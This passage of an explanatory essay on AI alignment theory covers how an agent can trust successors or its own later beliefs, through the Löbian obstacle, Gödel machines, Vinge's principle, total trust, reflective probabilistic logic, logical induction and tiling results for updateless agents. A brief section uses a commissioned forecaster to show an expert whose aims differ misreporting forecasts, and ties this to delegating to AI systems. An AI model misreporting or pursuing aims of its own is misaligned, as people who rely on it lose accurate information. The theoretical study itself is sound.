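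The limit returns when HOL is used to prove that all its own theorems are true. In 2006 John Harrison used the prover HOL Light to verify a model of its own core, which is only about 400 lines of code. He proved that the logic was consistent in two separate proofs, each of which required a change. For one, he removed the axiom that there are infinitely many objects from the logic he was checking. For the other, he kept that axiom but added a stronger one to the logic he used to check it. Either way, the logic that did the checking was stronger than the one it checked. The work was still useful, because a mistake in a prover's code is much more likely than a contradiction in its axioms.

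### Machines that prove their own rewrites

In the 2000s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that the change will serve its goal better than continuing as it is.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine runs into the Löbian obstacle whenever the new version would check proofs in the same theory.

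The machine also has trouble establishing how well it would do if it continued unchanged, which it must do to prove that a change is better. If its theory were inconsistent, it could prove anything, so it might happen to find a faulty proof in favour of the best possible plan and adopt it. Because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any change is strictly better than leaving itself alone.

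The gate in Amin's 2026 design requires only a proof that the changed system is a conservative extension of the old one. The proof doesn't have to show that the change is the best available or that later changes will be good. If each change preserves the system's earlier behaviour, so does any series of changes, and no version has to trust the judgement of the next.

Even the gate's rule can change, but only if another gate one level up approves the change. Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, stays outside this system of gates and has to be trustworthy from the start.

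A rule that preserves everything the system already does also preserves its mistakes. Amin's gate could accept a new meaning for a list of bare numbers because such a list had no meaning before. If the original system had calculated 1 + 2 as 4, the gate would have rejected a correction to 3.

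## Trusting a reasoner whose choices cannot be predicted

Deep Blue's programmers let it play Kasparov because they expected it to do well, although they couldn't foresee its moves and never proved that those moves were good. Most trust in experts likewise depends on probabilities instead of proofs. A reasoner that works with probabilities avoids some of the limits that Löb's theorem places on a parent program.

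Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted all its moves. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play at least as well by making the same moves. Nobody on the team could play that well. The principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact choices of a more intelligent one. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, which most adults can play perfectly.

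A reader of the Arbital article objects that someone could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program with pen and paper. That is true, but working through the 20 billion moves that the machine searched before choosing would take about 630 years at one a second. The principle therefore applies to predictors with limited time. It is also consistent with a weaker player guessing some of the moves, such as an obvious recapture, because copying only the obvious moves won't make anyone a grandmaster.

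### Surer of the result than of the moves

A player can expect to score 50% against an equal and 99% against someone rated 800 Elo points lower, so a spectator becomes more confident that a chess program will beat a given opponent as the program improves. The spectator also finds its next move harder to guess.

A track record is one source of this confidence. A machine that loses 1% of its games at random has about a 5% chance of playing 300 games without a loss, so such a record is fairly good evidence that a machine loses less than 1% of its games, at least against similar opponents.

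Knowing how a reasoner was designed can justify trust in situations its track record doesn't cover. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible continuations, and this justified an abstract belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end, even in positions it had never encountered. That belief could still be wrong in detail, as the team found when it set the importance of king safety too high, and test games are a good way to catch such mistakes. With a trained neural network, developers have to rely much more on the track record, because nobody wrote down the procedure it follows.

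An agent that designs its own successor faces the same problem as the programmers. It has to approve the design by reasoning about whatever the successor might do, without knowing what it will do. The parent program at the dam did this when it proved a statement about *every* action its successor could take. Even a chess player who decides to think for another minute is trusting thoughts that haven't occurred yet, and wouldn't bother if those thoughts were likely to be aimed at losing.

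### When to let someone else decide

Philosophers have tried to define what it means to defer to someone whose opinions one doesn't yet know. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a *reflection principle* for a person's own later opinions, and others have applied the same form to experts. Let π be your probabilities and P the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. For any particular set of opinions ρ and any statement A, the principle requires

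π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A).

So if you learn that the expert's opinions are ρ, you should adopt ρ as your own.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this principle fails for modest experts, who are not certain that they are the expert. Suppose you want to defer to the best forecaster in a team, and she is only 80% sure that she is the best. If you learned that the best forecaster's opinions were hers, you would be certain that she was the best, but the principle would require you to be only 80% sure, as she is.

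A popular repair is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that they were the expert. But some experts nobody should defer to also satisfy this principle. For example, if either a or b is true, and an expert always gives 80% to the false one, the expert could work out the truth by learning which opinions were the expert's. This expert therefore satisfies the repaired principle, but anyone who let them place bets on their behalf would lose every time.

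Dorst and colleagues propose a condition between the two, which they call *total trust*. Let X be any quantity that depends on the facts, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the profit from a plan. Let E(X) be the expert's estimate of it and Eπ(X) yours. You totally trust the expert if, for every X and every threshold t,

Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If all you learn is that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t.

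"Deference Done Better" proves that you totally trust an expert exactly when, for every possible decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by choosing on your present opinions. Part of the proof is simple. Suppose trust fails for some plan, so that you expect it to earn clearly less than £100 even after learning that the expert expects £100 or more. Someone offers you a choice between the plan and a fixed payment just under £100. The expert would choose the plan whenever their estimate is £100 or more, so you would expect to do better by always taking the payment.

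You also totally trust an expert exactly when you expect their estimates to be at least as accurate as your own by every measure that rewards honest reporting. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this result from measures that score each estimate separately to measures that score them all together. The original theorem assumes a finite number of possible states of the world.

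Real expertise covers only some subjects, but one can apply the condition to a single subject. *Local Trust* gives the example of Alice, who forecasts rain. Scaled to 30 equally likely days, the figures are:

| Alice's probability of rain | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 10 | 7 |
| 25% | 12 | 3 |
| 0% | 6 | 0 |

Without a forecast, your probability of rain is 12 in 30, or 40%. If you learn that Alice's figure is at least 75%, yours becomes 9 in 12, or 75%. If hers is at most 25%, yours falls to 3 in 18, or about 17%. The same pattern holds at the other thresholds, so you totally trust her about rain. But you don't obey the reflection principle, because on days when she says exactly 75%, your probability is 70%.

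Now suppose you are organising an outdoor event. Hiring a tent costs £100 and prevents £200 of damage if it rains, so it gains you £100 on a wet day and loses you £100 on a dry one. With your 40% probability of rain, you wouldn't hire one, and would gain nothing. Alice would hire one whenever her probability was above 50%, which happens on 12 of the 30 days, 9 wet and 3 dry. Her choices would gain you an average of £20 a day over the 30 days, so you would rather let her decide.

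Hearing the forecast and then deciding yourself can be even better. Suppose the tent costs £72 and prevents £100 of damage, so it is worth hiring only if the chance of rain is above 72%. Alice would hire it when she says 75%, but after hearing that forecast you would put the chance at 70%, which is too low to justify hiring it. You gain an average of £1.20 if you let her decide, and £1.87 if you hear her forecast and hire the tent only when she is certain.

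*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) recommends this second approach for AI systems that outperform human experts. On its account, people should weigh a system's output as part of their total evidence instead of letting it replace their own judgement. They would then keep using their expertise, and would have a reason to oversee the system for the sake of accuracy as well as for moral reasons. However, people need time to think about each output, and someone who knows very little about the subject may have nothing useful to add.

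### Good beliefs and the wrong aims

The theorem about total trust assumes that the expert decides using their own probabilities but *your* preferences. Suppose instead that the tent company pays Alice a commission whenever she hires the £100 tent. Her forecasts don't change, and she still cares about your money, but she now cares about her commission just as much.

| Alice's commission | When she hires the tent | Your average gain |
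|---|---|---|
| £40 | 75% or 100% chance of rain | £20 |
| £60 | 25% chance of rain or more | £0 |
| £120 | Always | −£20 |

With a commission of £40, Alice does what you would want. When she thinks rain is 25% likely, the tent costs you £50 on average, which is more than her commission, so she doesn't hire it. With a commission of £60, she hires it on those days too, and you gain nothing by letting her decide. With £120, you would do better to ignore her and never hire a tent. So delegation can be worthwhile even when aims differ somewhat, but accurate beliefs don't make up for a large enough difference. Better forecasts might make things worse if Alice used them to pursue her commission at your expense.

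You could ask for her forecast and make the decision yourself, so that you use her beliefs without letting her act on them. But you would hear only what she chose to say. With a commission of £120, she would have a reason to report 100% every day, and if she did, you would learn nothing about the weather from her reports.

A track record doesn't always show the difference either. If the tent company paid nothing until next year, this year's decisions would look perfect. Deep Blue's aims were much easier to judge because its programmers wrote the scoring system it used to compare positions and shared its goal of winning at chess.

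### What changes when "provable" becomes "probable"

By Löb's theorem, a theory can prove "if this is provable, it is true" only for statements it already proves. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the corresponding rule doesn't hold for a reasoner that works with probabilities.

Löb's proof relies on the fact that if a theory proves A, it can also prove that it proves A. A reasoner that knows its own probabilities only approximately loses a little precision at this step. If it gives A a probability of 99.1%, it may be sure that the figure is above 99% without being sure that it is at least 99.1%.

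Any nonzero loss, however small, is enough to stop the proof. Let B be a sentence equivalent to "if B has a probability of at least 99%, then A". The steps of Löb's argument now lead only to "if B has a probability of at least 99.1%, then A". This is weaker than B because it leaves out probabilities between 99% and 99.1%, so B doesn't follow.

Armstrong also found a counterexample. Let A be 0 = 1, and suppose the reasoner knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. It can then prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 99%. Because this rules out the condition in "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 99%, then 0 = 1", the reasoner can prove that conditional without proving 0 = 1.

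This removes an obstacle to trust but gives no reason for it, because a reasoner can know that it will never be confident of a contradiction and still be badly overconfident about the weather.

Later that spring's discussion built on a related result that MIRI had announced in March. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes how Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that no language like that of arithmetic can define its own truth. Such a language can still contain a symbol P for the probabilities that a reasoner gives to its sentences, including sentences about P. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b, their scheme requires:

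if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

The reasoner is certain of its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but may be uncertain of their exact values. Consider the sentence "This sentence has a probability below 30%." If the reasoner gave the sentence a probability of 29%, it would be certain that this probability was below 30%, and so certain that the sentence was true. If it gave 31%, it would be certain that the sentence was false. The only consistent probability is exactly 30%. The reasoner is sure that this probability lies between 29.999% and 30.001%, but gives a 30% chance that it is below 30%.

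The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no practical way to calculate them. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result, cautions that the Löbian obstacle remains until someone produces a computable version and shows how a self-modifying agent would use it.

There is also a limit that resembles Gödel's. We can see from outside that the reasoner's probabilities satisfy the scheme, but, as *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves, the reasoner must give zero probability to the joint claim that they are coherent and obey a version of the scheme stated in its own language. Its author had hoped that the reasoner could give this claim some small positive probability and then strengthen itself by assuming the claim was true, but the proof rules that out.

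### Learning to trust one's later beliefs

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. A *logical inductor* revises its probabilities each day as a slow, reliable process supplies more proofs. Each probability acts as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The inductor must set prices so that no trader using a fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

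This condition makes the inductor learn from track records. Suppose a fast program produces a new statement every day, and all of them are theorems, though the proofs get longer and longer. The probability the inductor assigns to each day's statement approaches 1, even if the proof won't be found for years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest. The result requires the program to be fast, so it doesn't cover a stronger reasoner whose claims take enormous amounts of computing to produce.

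An inductor can even come to trust a stronger theory to some extent. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor that receives only proofs from PA is almost certain on day n, once n is large enough, that no ZFC proof of up to f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction. This holds for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But the inductor never becomes certain that ZFC is consistent.

Its trust in its own later beliefs has a precise form. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be statements that a fast program can list, and let f(n) be some day after day n. (A program must be able to work out f(n) in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of f(n).) Write qₙ for the probability that the inductor will give φₙ on day f(n). Let pₙ be a threshold between 0 and 1, which may depend continuously on the inductor's prices so far, and let δₙ be a positive fraction. A fast program must be able to compute both.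 The weight wₙ is

- 0 if qₙ ≤ pₙ,
- (qₙ − pₙ)/δₙ if qₙ is between pₙ and pₙ + δₙ,
- 1 if qₙ > pₙ + δₙ.

Then

Eₙ(φₙ × wₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ).

Here φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n. The symbol ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

For example, if pₙ is 95%, the theorem means roughly that the inductor's current probability for a statement is at least 95%, conditional on its later probability for that statement being above 95%. This has the same form as total trust, with the inductor's later self as the expert.

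A sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Let φₙ be "On day f(n), I will give this statement a probability below 50%." If the later probability is 50% or more, the statement is false, so the inductor is right not to trust its later belief. The gradual weight avoids this by giving almost no importance to later probabilities barely above the threshold. The δₙ can shrink towards zero but must stay positive.

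The theorem covers less than one might want from a theory of trust:

- It is about the same inductor's beliefs on a later day. A reasoner with a different method, or one that receives different evidence, is outside its scope, and so are anyone's aims.
- It holds in the limit, with no general deadline for when the error becomes small. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.
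- It says little about rare events. If the inductor expects wₙ to be only 0.001, an error of 0.01 makes the inequality useless on that day.

### An agent with no reason to change itself

A parent has to trust its successor's actions as well as its beliefs. In their 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the opportunity, it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self.

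Many agents fail this test. In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that considers only what is best after seeing heads will keep its $10, but before the toss it would want to modify itself so that it would pay.

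*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. For each possible observation, the agent chooses the action that would have the highest expected value according to the beliefs it held before observing anything, so it pays the $10 without having to force itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a single plan covering every situation in one calculation. It is easy to prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. But the result leaves out Vinge's principle, because the agent settles all its later choices at the start and never has to trust choices it cannot predict.

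The main theorem is about Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, which makes each choice separately. This agent can have trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice has an 80% chance of being red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green $2. It may therefore press red both times, although it would get more by forcing itself to press green both times.

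The theorem therefore needs several assumptions. Suppose the controller at the dam can weld a control today so that a gate opens exactly halfway if there is a storm tomorrow.

1. *Limited self-modification.* Each modification fixes the agent's response to just one other observation, and the response can't itself be a modification. Welding the control fixes only what happens in tomorrow's storm.
2. *Fine-grained fairness.* Welding the control is worth the same as pretending to weld it and then choosing to open the gate halfway. The world doesn't reward or punish the modification itself.
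3. *Faith in Joint Argmax.* Consider the best combination of an action today and an action tomorrow. If the agent takes the best action today and knows only that its later self will choose tomorrow's part of the best combination, it expects at least as much as that combination is really worth.
4. *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the action that looks best for tomorrow on its own is also tomorrow's part of the best combination. This excludes cases like the two buttons.
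5. *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it always chooses the action with the highest expected value. It doesn't need to know which action that will be.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a modification to its best ordinary action. The proof compares the two in steps:

1. By fairness, welding the control is worth the same as pretending to weld it and opening the gate halfway tomorrow.
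2. That can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary action today and any action tomorrow.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best combination is worth no more than taking the best ordinary action today and leaving the later self to choose its part.
4. By action coordination, the later self does this simply by choosing what looks best tomorrow.
5. The agent already knows that its later self will choose what looks best, so this condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action today.

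The agent never works out how far its later self will open the gate. It relies on knowing how its later self decides, much as Deep Blue's programmers relied on knowing how the program chose its moves.

### Knowing how good a choice will be

Demski and colleagues criticise the third assumption themselves. An agent can reasonably know that its later self will choose the best action, but the assumption also requires the agent to know how good that action will be, or to overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

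Suppose the best move in some position gives a 90% chance of winning, but an agent that hasn't yet analysed the position expects its later choice to give only 70%. If the agent can force the best move now, and sees that this gives a 90% chance, it will prefer to do so. The agent interferes unnecessarily because it underestimates its later self. Overestimating its later self doesn't cause this problem, so the assumption allows it.

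The theorem has other weaknesses. The agent has to reason about its own expectations, which brings back the difficulties that Christiano and colleagues studied in 2013. The theorem also covers only very small modifications. Demski and colleagues think it should be possible to allow larger ones, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

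A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces the third assumption with a weaker one, that the agent underestimates the value of the best combination by at most ε. Under this assumption, the agent never prefers a modification by more than ε. If the agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the results, the average size of its error approaches zero under further conditions.

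An average error that approaches zero still allows occasional large errors. An agent that misjudged itself badly only on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would meet this standard. Such errors might be acceptable in a long series of small bets, but one unnecessary modification at the dam could be permanent.

The paper also has to replace the knowledge that the original agent had. One option is to assume that the agent's choice in one situation reveals nothing about its choice in another. A second is to accept that the agent may not find the best policy overall. The third is for the agent to commit to exploring by trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently.

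Exploration was the problem in an earlier proof, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, because an agent that sometimes explores doesn't always choose the best action. The later paper avoids this by making exploration so rare that its effect on average performance disappears. This approach doesn't help with a decision that arises only once. Exploration could also be disastrous at the dam, where the agent might try keeping every gate shut through a storm.

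All of this concerns an agent and a later self that share the same beliefs. The paper leaves open what happens when a successor learns separately and forms its own beliefs. A person who hands decisions to an AI system is relying on such a separate learner, and may also not know how the system makes decisions or what its aims are.
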